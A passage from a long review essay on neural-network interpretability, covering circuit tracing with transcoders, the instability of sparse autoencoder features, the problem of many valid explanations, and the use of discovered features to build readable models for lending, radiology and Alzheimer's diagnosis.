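Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes the information at each position. The researchers trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that takes a block's input and imitates its output. In their version, features that read from one layer can contribute to the output of every later block, which shortens the chains of steps that people have to follow. They then replaced the original blocks with the transcoder, kept the attention parts,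 and called the result a replacement model.

This is the kind of explanation that Rudin attacked. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Still, Rudin was worried about even a surrogate that is wrong 10% of the time.

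So to explain individual outputs, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt instead of using this one. They run the original model on the prompt, calculate the transcoder's error at every block and every word, and add these errors back as fixed numbers. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine where the model moves information, and the factors that rescale the activations. Goodfire, another company that studies the internals of models, describes the same correction in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*.

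The correction makes the local model's outputs match the original's exactly, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the local model to a straight-line approximation of a curve, which is exact at one point and drifts away from the curve elsewhere.

The researchers draw the local model as a graph, with arrows showing how strongly each feature affects later features and the output. The added errors appear as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but have no causes of their own. In one example graph, features rather than error nodes accounted for 61% of the influence by a strict measure and 80% by a more lenient one. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software that had been disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words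 were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request.

### Testing the graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues use the graph to form hypotheses and then test them on the original model, as the analyst did with her four neurons. This can work well, as their example of addition shows. Given "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95, and the graph suggests two main routes to the answer. One uses the 6 and the 9 to get the final digit, 5, while the other estimates that the sum is roughly 92. The model combines the two results.

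To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final digit of 36. The features on the final-digit route weakened, while those for the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and 9 + 9 could explain the final 8. But when they suppressed the features for the final digit of 59 instead, the model answered 91, whereas the same reasoning (6 + 6) predicts 92. The experiments support the claim that there are two separate routes, but not a detailed account of what the model does when one route fails.

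Results on a larger scale were similarly mixed. When the researchers switched off one feature, the graph ranked the effects on other features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but the discrepancies grew with each further layer.

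Some choices in these tests also made success more likely. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They kept the attention patterns fixed too. A stricter test would choose the layers in advance and predict the size of each effect as well as its direction, which Ameisen and colleagues agree their graphs should ideally allow.

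The fixed attention patterns can also hide the step that people most want explained. In one multiple-choice prompt, the model correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks words following the letter B, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although an inactive feature can be what matters. When Haiku answers questions about familiar people, features for the person's name suppress others that would have made it decline to answer. To explain why it invents an answer, researchers have to find out why those other features were inactive.

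The labels people give to features can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled several when relying only on examples of text. They had taken a feature for "6 + 9" to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. Similarly, a feature in the bank's network labelled "irregular income" might respond only to irregular income among taxi drivers, and nobody has a complete list of records on which to check it.

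### Different features from the same network

An SAE starts training from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeated the training, changing only these starting numbers. In an SAE with 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features reappeared. Older designs that use the penalty in the formula above were more stable than newer ones that limit the number of active features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

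Some of this instability may do little harm. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare patterns in the wording. Runs that produced different individual features still produced the same small groups of directions.

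Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* how two SAEs can find different features in the same network. Language models arrange many concepts along curves or surfaces rather than single directions. Days of the week, for example, lie on a loop. If the bank's network arranged applicants' ages along a curve, one SAE might divide the curve at 30 and 40 and another at 35 and 45. Both could reconstruct the activations well, but neither would have found the only correct features for age. Changing one feature often works badly because it can push the activations off the curve, to a point that doesn't correspond to any age. In the paper, moving activations along a curve produced smooth changes in the model's answers.

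Given these findings, an easy safeguard is to train several SAEs and keep only the claims that hold in all of them. But a bank looking for faults can't dismiss unstable features as unimportant. A rare phrase that makes the network refuse an application might have almost no effect on average and still decide the outcome for a few people.

### Random features that pass the tests

A safeguard of that kind doesn't show whether the stable features are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover the right features, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct size and sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs captured about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (one of them found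 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, TopK found 43% and the others 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

Nobody knows the correct features for a real language model, so the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with ones whose training they restricted. In one version, they set the features' directions at random and kept them fixed. In another, they randomly set and fixed the encoder, which determines the inputs each feature responds to. In a "soft-frozen" version, training could adjust the random directions within a limit.

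The researchers used the standard tests, including a causal test like the analyst's. In one example, they transfer some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" inside the model. A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 on this test, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.73. In another test, a language model labeled the features from examples, and the researchers checked whether the labels predicted when each feature would be active. Trained SAEs scored 0.90 on this test, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.87.

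These close matches are less damaging than they seem, because the soft-frozen SAEs were only partly random. Their directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees from where they started, which leaves room to learn. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse, capturing about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE, and scoring roughly 0.6 on the causal test. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

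Even so, the results limit what a successful intervention can prove. The Paris test includes a search for the best features to transfer, and with tens of thousands to choose from, even random directions can be combined into a fairly good edit. The edit shows that changing those directions has the stated effect, but not that the network itself has a part for "which country a city is in". An analyst who reports such a result should run the same search on random directions and say how much better her features did. Adebayo and colleagues applied similar reasoning to saliency maps when they randomised the network's weights.

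### Many valid explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether a network has only one explanation that passes the tests. They chose a task small enough to list every candidate explanation. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each had to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

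The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave the right answers with everything else removed. They found 85, each of which allowed 536 readings on average. A reading assigns logical operations such as AND and OR to the neurons in a way that fits their activations. In total, this gave more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and using swaps like the analyst's to look for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

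The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, though usually more than one. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

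Many of these explanations differ only in where they place the same algorithm, and some may be true at once, for instance if the network does the same job twice. The test for circuits is also weak, because showing that a part of the network could produce the answer alone doesn't establish that the network relies on that part. The inputs were only zeros and ones with some noise added, so they offered few chances to expose a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show why.

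Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each model has one ideal explanation, made up of its own internal computations. That may be so, but people need a shorter version, and there is more than one way to shorten it. Williams and colleagues don't see this as a problem, arguing that biologists also describe organisms at several levels. They say researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the network's behaviour.

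This attitude suits an engineer better than a regulator. Suppose one analyst traces the refusal to late payments and another traces it to the postcode, and both explanations pass every test. The engineer can use whichever helps with the repair, but the regulator has to decide whether the bank broke the law. Testing more of the network would help, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the parts it leaves out. The regulator could also ignore both explanations, change the postcode in the record and see whether the decision changes.

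### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

SAEs became popular because researchers thought single neurons were too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) challenges part of that view. It reports that describing a language model's computation takes no more active MLP neurons than SAE features.

In one of their tests, the model had to choose a verb form that agrees with the subject, and a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control its choice. Another test used questions that need two steps, such as going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers found small groups of neurons for individual steps, including one that maps a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

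This evidence matters more for Rudin's objection than another successful SAE experiment would, because neurons are the network's own parts. Nobody has to train a second network to find them, so they have no reconstruction error and don't vary with an SAE's random initialization. Intervening on 100 neurons comes close to the five-step test at the beginning, which involved no imitation.

However, a circuit with few neurons isn't necessarily one that people can read. Ameisen and colleagues had found their transcoder features clearly easier to interpret than neurons, even after discarding weak neuron activity. The two findings are compatible if a few hundred neurons can control a behaviour while many of them also do unrelated work. Choosing neurons also doesn't remove the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, since all of their rival circuits consisted of neurons.

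### Is the whole project misguided?

Some critics think better tools won't help. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that nobody forecasts the weather by following single molecules. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons. In this approach, called representation engineering, researchers find the pattern that goes with a property such as honesty and then strengthen or weaken it.

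Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is about size. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can grasp might take up a kilobyte. If a text that short could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably be far smaller too. This is close to the third step of Rudin's dilemma, where a perfect explanation makes the black box unnecessary. They add that a summary drops the unusual cases first, although these are often the dangerous ones.

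Critics also point to the poor record of attempts to read models' internals. In a 2021 study, researchers thought they knew what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of texts. At Google DeepMind, a team spent months locating the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

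Williams and colleagues reject the charge that the field is reductionist. They argue that a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones, and that researchers need not treat the smallest as the most real. A forecaster who explains rain by a cold front, for example, has described a mechanism. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also call AI models complex systems and liken the study of them to biology. They make the comparison on Neuronpedia, a website with tools for studying language models, where researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have repeated and extended the work on circuit tracing. On this point the two sides differ mainly over which parts to study, since representation engineering also reads and changes a network's internals.

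The argument from size works against complete explanations but not partial ones. "Haiku works out the final digit and the rough size of the sum separately" is a short sentence about one skill, and nobody could rebuild Haiku from it. These replies don't deal with the unusual cases, though, where the evidence supports the critics. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs missed precisely the rare directions, and Anthropic's graph failed on the prompt with scrambled spelling.

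The track record is worse for SAEs than for the field as a whole. The critics' list includes saliency maps, which don't study a network's parts, and omits Anthropic's circuit tracing, which had appeared two months before the list. Both sides agree that the outcome depends on the unproven assumption that networks reason by processes people can grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt this assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe it, but call it a conjecture and say that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true.

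### What the bank could claim

For a high-stakes decision, how far such findings can be trusted depends on what the bank wants to conclude from them.

Reading the internals could support a claim about one mechanism. After enough successful swaps, the analyst might report that overwriting four particular neurons changed the output as predicted, to within three percentage points, for 460 of 500 pairs of applicants. She should add how well four randomly chosen neurons did, and whether she picked the layer before or after seeing the results. Such a report would be more informative than a SHAP score because an auditor can test its prediction. But it wouldn't explain why the applicant was refused unless she also showed that those neurons made the difference in the applicant's own case.

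The findings are better suited to a search for faults, because a doubtful explanation can still lead to a real fault. Suppose an SAE turns up a feature that seems to respond to a particular district, and strengthening it lowers the predicted chance of repayment. Even if the label is wrong or the feature doesn't reappear in another run, the bank can take 1,000 applications, change only the postcode and count how many decisions change. If 60 do, the bank has found a fault, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on the SAE. Without the SAE, the bank might not have thought of testing the postcode. When a model uses hundreds of input variables and scanned documents, that is a real advantage over explanations that only cover what somebody has already asked about.

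A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. If a fault affects one applicant in 1,000 and the analyst traces 500 randomly chosen decisions, she has a 39% chance of including at least one affected case. Even if she traces an affected case, she may miss the fault, because it may lie in an error node, an attention pattern or a feature that stayed inactive.

For the same reasons, none of this work can support an assurance about the whole network. The graphs describe one prompt at a time, and the successful interventions concern single skills such as addition or grammar. To assure a regulator that the network never uses postcodes unlawfully, the bank would have to show that no part of the network, explained or unexplained, could do so for any application it might receive. With the additive table, the regulator only has to check that no term contains the postcode and then ask whether the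 remaining variables act as proxies for it.

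## Building interpretable models from what is found inside opaque ones

The bank would not have to vouch for its whole network if it used the network only for research. Analysts could look inside it for useful patterns, add the ones they understood to the additive table, and use the table to make lending decisions. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recommend sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this kind of work. They write that researchers who know which concepts a black box relies on can build an inherently interpretable model that uses only the concepts they want, citing Rudin for the idea of such a model.

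The argument has four premises:

1. Opaque networks learn features that help to predict an outcome, including some that people had not thought of using.
2. Researchers can isolate some of these features and name them correctly.
3. They can build a readable model from the named features.
4. They can judge that model by itself, by reading it and testing it on new cases.

Some evidence suggests that networks find things people have missed. Peng and colleagues cite studies in which models that used all the available data predicted better than models limited to variables that people had specified. This gap suggests that existing theories leave something out, though what they leave out may be many small details that nobody can put into words.

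Rudin argued that an explanation of a black box is either wrong somewhere or good enough to replace it. If the bank is looking for a readable model, it wants an explanation that can replace the network. A mismatch with the network isn't necessarily a failure either, because the new model has to predict repayments rather than copy the network, and it may be right where the two disagree.

### The portable scanner

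Suppose a hospital has a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and is right 93% of the time. (The figures in this example are invented.) Analysts train an SAE on its activations and find five features that predict the diagnosis. Radiologists look at the images that activate each feature most strongly and name the features: a white patch in the lung, air-filled airways visible against the white, a blurred edge of the heart, fluid at the base of the lung, and the word "portable" in the corner of the image.

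The word helps predict pneumonia at this hospital because staff take a portable scanner to patients too ill to leave their beds, and these patients have pneumonia more often. But it describes the equipment, as in Rudin's anecdote about an X-ray network. Peng and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues among several reports of medical models that used illegitimate or spurious clues.

An algorithm fits a point score to the hospital's records. A white patch is worth 2 points and each of the other four features 1 point, and a total of 3 or more counts as pneumonia. The analysts then remove the scanner feature and fit the score again. The other points and the cut-off stay the same. On 1,000 new X-rays, the two scores differ only for patients who have exactly 2 points from the medical signs and were scanned in bed:

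| Points from the four medical signs | Patients | With pneumonia | Mistakes with scanner feature | Mistakes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 300 | 270 | 30 | 30 |
| Exactly 2, portable scanner | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Exactly 2, fixed scanner | 120 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 or 1 | 500 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 370 | 90 | 130 |

Removing the feature lowers accuracy from 91% to 87%, so on a routine test it would seem worth keeping. A second hospital has the same mix of patients but uses portable scanners for everyone. There, all 200 patients with exactly 2 points get a third point, and the five-feature score wrongly diagnoses 130 of them. With its 60 other mistakes, its accuracy is 81%. The four-feature score still makes 130 mistakes in total, so its accuracy stays at 87%.

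The four-feature score has a serious weakness, though, because at the first hospital it misses 60 very ill patients whom the scanner feature would have caught. The word "portable" was standing in for something doctors care about. The hospital can record that directly, with 1 point for being too ill to leave bed:

| Model | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 93% | 82% |
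| Score with scanner feature | 91% | 81% |
| Score without it | 87% | 87% |
| Score with "too ill to leave bed" instead | 91% | 91% |

To get this far, the analysts had to read the name of a feature, know how hospitals use scanners, and replace the feature with something better. They could not have done this by imitating the network as closely as possible.

### Turning features into a concept bottleneck

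One way to build the readable model is to use the discovered features as a concept bottleneck. Designers of the original bottleneck models needed training images in which people had already labelled the concepts. Later designers had a language model propose concepts for a task and then fitted a layer to a finished network to detect them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, object that there is no guarantee that the finished network can detect what somebody has proposed. They reverse the order:

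1. They train an SAE on the activations of CLIP, a network that its makers trained to match pictures with their captions. This step needs no labels.
2. They name the features. CLIP represents words and pictures in the same space, so they compare each feature's direction with the 20,000 most common English words and choose the closest.
3. They freeze the SAE and fit a linear classifier to the strengths of the named features, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at or near zero.

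On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the resulting model was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier fitted directly to the same CLIP activations. Rao and colleagues used the same named features for three other datasets. Compared with linear classifiers, their models were no less accurate on photographs of scenes and 2.8 percentage points less accurate on the worst of the three datasets. They were also usually more accurate than earlier bottlenecks whose designers had chosen concepts for each task.

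Rao and colleagues also ran a real experiment much like the one with the scanner, using the Waterbirds dataset. In the training photographs, every waterbird has water behind it and every landbird has land, but the test photographs mix the two. The researchers trained a model with five concepts for each class, then kept only the concepts that concerned the bird. Overall accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 71.3% to 86.6%. Accuracy fell by about two points on the combinations the model had seen in training.

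This approach depends on which concepts the SAE learns. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP's activations for ImageNet and found that it had no feature for 27–45% of the concepts in two lists derived from ImageNet. A hospital might likewise find that no feature matches a sign its doctors consider essential.

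Kulkarni and colleagues also measured how well each feature's name fitted it and whether the feature had the effect its name suggested. To measure the effect, they gave an image-describing model a blank white picture, forced one feature on, and compared the model's one-word description with the feature's name. About 19% of the features scored above average on both measures. By their counts, 49% of the features with well-fitting names had an above-average effect, compared with 41% of the rest, so a well-fitting name was only a weak sign of what a feature would do. This matters less for a bottleneck classifier, which reads the features' strengths without having to force any of them on.

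As a remedy, Kulkarni and colleagues delete the features that score worst on the two measures combined, freeze the others, and train a small set of new features to match concepts the user has specified. The training also has to restore the information lost in the deletion. On average, this hybrid improved how well names fit the features by 32.1% and the features' effects by 14.5%. It supplies better parts for a readable classifier, but they tested it by steering models that describe or generate images, not on a prediction task.

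### Turning features into hypotheses

The bank's loan officers write comments in their files, and the bank can add these to its table only if it knows which facts in them matter. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, offer a method for finding out, called HypotheSAEs. For the bank it would work like this:

1. A language network turns each comment into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, and an SAE learns about a thousand features from these lists.
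2. A regression with a sparsity penalty predicts repayment from the features. The analyst adjusts the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
3. A language model sees comments that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, and proposes a description of the difference. It does this several times. A second language model applies each description to 200 comments, and the analyst keeps the one that best matches the feature.
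4. The second model marks fresh comments as fitting each description or not, and an ordinary regression tests whether these yes-or-no marks predict repayment.

The final regression uses the descriptions and no longer needs the SAE's features. Movva and colleagues prove how much predictive power can be lost in the switch. Let S(Z) be the difference in the average outcome between texts where the feature Z is active and texts where it isn't, and let S(Ẑ) be the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the description Ẑ. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

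S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. Suppose repayment is 30 percentage points lower when the feature is active, precision and recall are both 85%, and the feature and the description each apply to 10% of comments. Then δ is 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, and the description is guaranteed to separate borrowers by at least 13 points. If the feature separated them by only 15 points, precision and recall would both have to exceed about 87% to guarantee any separation, so the final test on fresh texts is essential.

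Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets, which covered clicks on headlines, restaurant ratings and the party of speakers in the US Congress. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 passed a strict significance test on new texts, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three rival methods. For instance, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer.

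One of their comparisons comes close to the control group that a fair test needs. An earlier study had found 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Counts of these phrases alone predicted the party with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding 33 hypotheses from the SAE raised it to 0.74. The advantage over asking a language model for hypotheses directly was much smaller, at 0.70 against 0.68, and on restaurant reviews the language model's hypotheses predicted slightly better. But one of its best was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which practically restates the rating. The SAE's hypotheses mentioned food poisoning and dishonest business practices. (Some of the difference may come from the data, since the most expensive rivals saw at most 20,000 texts and HypotheSAEs used up to 200,000.)

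Peng and colleagues use these results to respond to the disappointing tests that led Google DeepMind to give SAEs a lower priority. In one test, on 113 tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. The researchers in those tests already knew which concept they wanted, but Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. They count a familiar concept as "unknown" if its relevance hasn't been recognised. For example, a researcher may understand surprise but not know that it predicts clicks.

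Peng and colleagues add that once the concept has a name, people can label the data for it directly, without the activations. An unreliable feature then does limited harm, because testing the concept on the labeled data will show whether it predicts anything.

Other researchers have extended the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adjusts the selection step for variables that the researcher specifies. If the hospital specified scanner type, the method would favour features that help predict pneumonia beyond what scanner type alone can predict. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates and tests hypotheses in bulk. This needs care, because if the hospital tested 1,000 useless features at the usual 5% level, about 50 would appear to matter by chance. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors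 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the discovered cues to build classifiers that recognise machine-written text, and reports that they perform strongly.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The clearest medical case is Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, in which a simple model replaced a very large one. The large model, Pleiades, is a 7-billion-parameter network from the company Prima Mente. It processes DNA fragments that circulate in the blood, including their methylation (chemical marks on the DNA). A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier research had linked to the disease.

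Probes showed that Pleiades represented both methylation and fragment length. To find out which of these the classifier used, Goodfire trained an SAE on the network's last layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

The researchers then measured fragment lengths directly. They computed seven statistics, such as the median length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate variables. Their training data covered 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. They repeated variable selection on 100 random resamplings of these people and kept the 11 variables selected at least 90 times. The final model is a logistic regression on those 11 variables. Its inputs come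 from sequencing machines, so it can be used without Pleiades.

On 25 people from a separate study, the simple fragment-length model scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 (barely useful) to 0.95 (nearly perfect). Models built in the same way from methylation or from estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54, but their intervals overlap widely with the first model's. A model with all three kinds of variable scored 0.84. Goodfire's text gives no score for Pleiades on these 25 people, so it is unclear how much accuracy the simpler model lost.

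This is a real instance of the building-block argument, but its validation is at an early stage. Goodfire says that tests on larger groups are under way and warns that fragment length might reflect how the researchers collected the data rather than the disease. Someone reading the model can see that the word "portable" doesn't belong in a diagnosis, but can't tell whether "short fragments in this region" is a sign of dying brain cells or of the way a clinic handled its blood samples. Resampling the same 81 people can't reveal a peculiarity that all their samples share. The separate study is a better check, and so is the finding that the combined model could not detect Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it isn't picking up signs of brain disease in general.

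Researchers might also have found the signal without Pleiades. Fragment length is already an active topic in cancer detection, and a team could have tried all three kinds of measurement from the start. Goodfire itself describes the network's contribution as helping researchers decide which hypotheses to test first.

### Rewriting a network as a program

For some small networks, researchers can carry out Rudin's replacement literally. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns a trained network into a short Python program. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory. At each step, the network computes a new memory hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) from the old memory and the next item, and then an output yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

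MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task without error. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, and looks at all the memory states that occur. If these fall into a few tight clusters or onto a regular grid, it replaces each state with bits or whole numbers. The functions f and g then become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce them.

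One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its memory states formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, the output digit and the carry. From the lookup tables it derived two rules:

- The output digit is 1 if one or all three of the carry and the two input digits are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

To add 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01), the program starts from the right. The digits 1 and 1 give 0 and a carry of 1. The digits 1 and 0 plus the carry give 0 and another carry, which becomes the leftmost digit. The result is 100, or 4. The network had learned this method, the same carrying that children learn, from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues then used verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. Proving this for the original network would be much harder.

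MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks and the language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, though language models have improved a great deal since then. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that the network couldn't learn perfectly, so the failures come from the translation. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in a lookup table, and no short formula fitted. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information as continuous quantities that MIPS couldn't turn into whole numbers.

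An exact translation can also be unreadable. For a network that adds the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplification step produced a program full of constants, such as 198 and 483, whose purpose is hard to guess. With that step, the program had five variables that store those numbers and a line that adds them.

Michaud and colleagues call their method a modest first attempt. They leave decimal numbers, much larger networks and transformers (the design behind most language models) to future work. The tasks it succeeds on have exact rules, most of which people already knew. Loan repayment and pneumonia have no such rules, so a short program for either would have to leave out much of what the network does.

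### When the name is wrong

The argument relies on features being named accurately, and Rao and colleagues show how easily the names can be wrong. When they removed the word "bridge" from their vocabulary, features for bridges were named "Prague" and "Lisbon". In another case, the concept "toaster" contributed to classifying a scene as a junkyard, which they attribute to the corroded surfaces in the picture. A person reading that explanation would misunderstand the model, even though every number in it was correct. The distance between a feature and its nearest word gives at least some warning, because people found features less consistent when that distance was greater.

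Misnaming a feature has different consequences in the two approaches. In a bottleneck, the classifier uses the feature's strength, not its name, so the model can predict well even when the name is wrong. In HypotheSAEs, the description has to predict the outcome. If radiologists had taken the scanner feature to mean "blurred ribs", they would have marked new images for blurred ribs and probably found no link with pneumonia. They would have missed a finding, but nobody would have deployed a model with a misleading term.

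Concept leakage can affect even a well-named feature. Suppose radiologists collect 400 X-rays without a white patch, 200 from fixed scanners and 200 from portable ones. The "white patch" feature is active on 10 of the images from fixed scanners and 50 of those from portable ones, so it still gives the model information about the scanner after the word "portable" has been removed. Something similar may have happened with the birds. After Rao and colleagues kept only the concepts about birds, their model still recognised 91.4% of waterbirds over water but only 71.3% of those over land. Some of the remaining concepts probably still responded to the background.

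### What the readable model leaves out

At the first hospital, the network was right 93% of the time and the five-feature score 91%. The two-point difference comes from parts of the network that nobody has named. Those parts might be picking up a real sign of pneumonia or another shortcut like the scanner, and the hospital can't tell which from overall accuracy. Testing at more hospitals would help, because a shortcut is more likely than a real sign to fail when the equipment or staff change.

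The loss in accuracy also depends on how many features readers can follow. Rao and colleagues lost almost none on ImageNet, but their classifier could use the SAE's whole dictionary. A doctor who wants a score with four or five terms has to accept a larger loss or find better terms. If the hospital decides the loss is too great, it has still learned roughly how much of the opaque model's accuracy depends on things nobody can explain.

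### The network underneath

The most serious objection to the bottleneck approach is that the opaque network is still there. The model of Rao and colleagues has the form

t(x) = h(s(c(x)))

where c is CLIP, s is the half of the SAE that computes the features, and h is the linear classifier. People can read h, but to find out whether a picture contains fur or water, the model still relies on CLIP. Rudin's bird classifier has the same limitation. If the hospital uses its network to detect the four signs, a patient can learn that a white patch counted for 2 points. She can't learn why the network thinks there is one.

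This is still an improvement on an opaque diagnosis, because a radiologist can check the picture for a white patch straight away, while a diagnosis may take days to confirm. The hospital could also have radiologists check the network's marks on a random sample of images every month to learn how often it marked each of the four signs wrongly on each scanner.

A better solution is to measure the concepts without the network. Radiologists could tick four boxes themselves, though this would take up their time. In the Alzheimer's study, the sequencing machine had already recorded the fragment lengths. HypotheSAEs only partly does this, because the language model that marks the texts is also opaque. But the model only marks whether a text fits a plain description, so people can check its answers by doing the same task on a sample.

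Some features may be impossible to extract from the network. If the network outperforms radiologists because it responds to a texture that no person can see, radiologists can't record whether that texture is present, and nobody may know how to write a formula for it. The approach works best for concepts that people can measure once somebody has pointed them out. Peng and colleagues also understand "unknown" concepts this way.

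Irregular income is such a concept. If the bank's analysts found a feature for it in the network, they could define it as the average difference between an applicant's monthly income and her monthly average for the year, divided by that average. Someone who earned 1,000 and 3,000 in alternate months would score 0.5, and someone with a fixed salary would score 0. The formula doesn't use her address, so the address can't affect the score as it could affect the network's own estimate. The bank would still have to check whether irregular income was itself a proxy for something it isn't allowed to use. But the applicant could work out her score from her bank statements and dispute the bank's figure if it was wrong.

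## What high-stakes decisions demand of each approach

A loan applicant who can work out her own score from her bank statements is well placed to dispute it. But other people need to understand the bank's model too. A loan officer has to combine its output with information the model doesn't use, an auditor has to find its faults across all cases, and a developer has to fix them. A method that serves one of them well may be no use to the others.

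### The applicant

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* defines a contestable decision as one where the person affected can examine the reasoning and challenge the point she disagrees with. The additive table makes a decision contestable in this sense, but LIME and SHAP don't, because she would be challenging an approximation of the network. A counterfactual that the bank has tested on the network itself makes the decision partly contestable. She can object that her debts are lower than the bank thinks, or ask an auditor to repeat the test, but she can't dispute the network's reasons because she doesn't know them.

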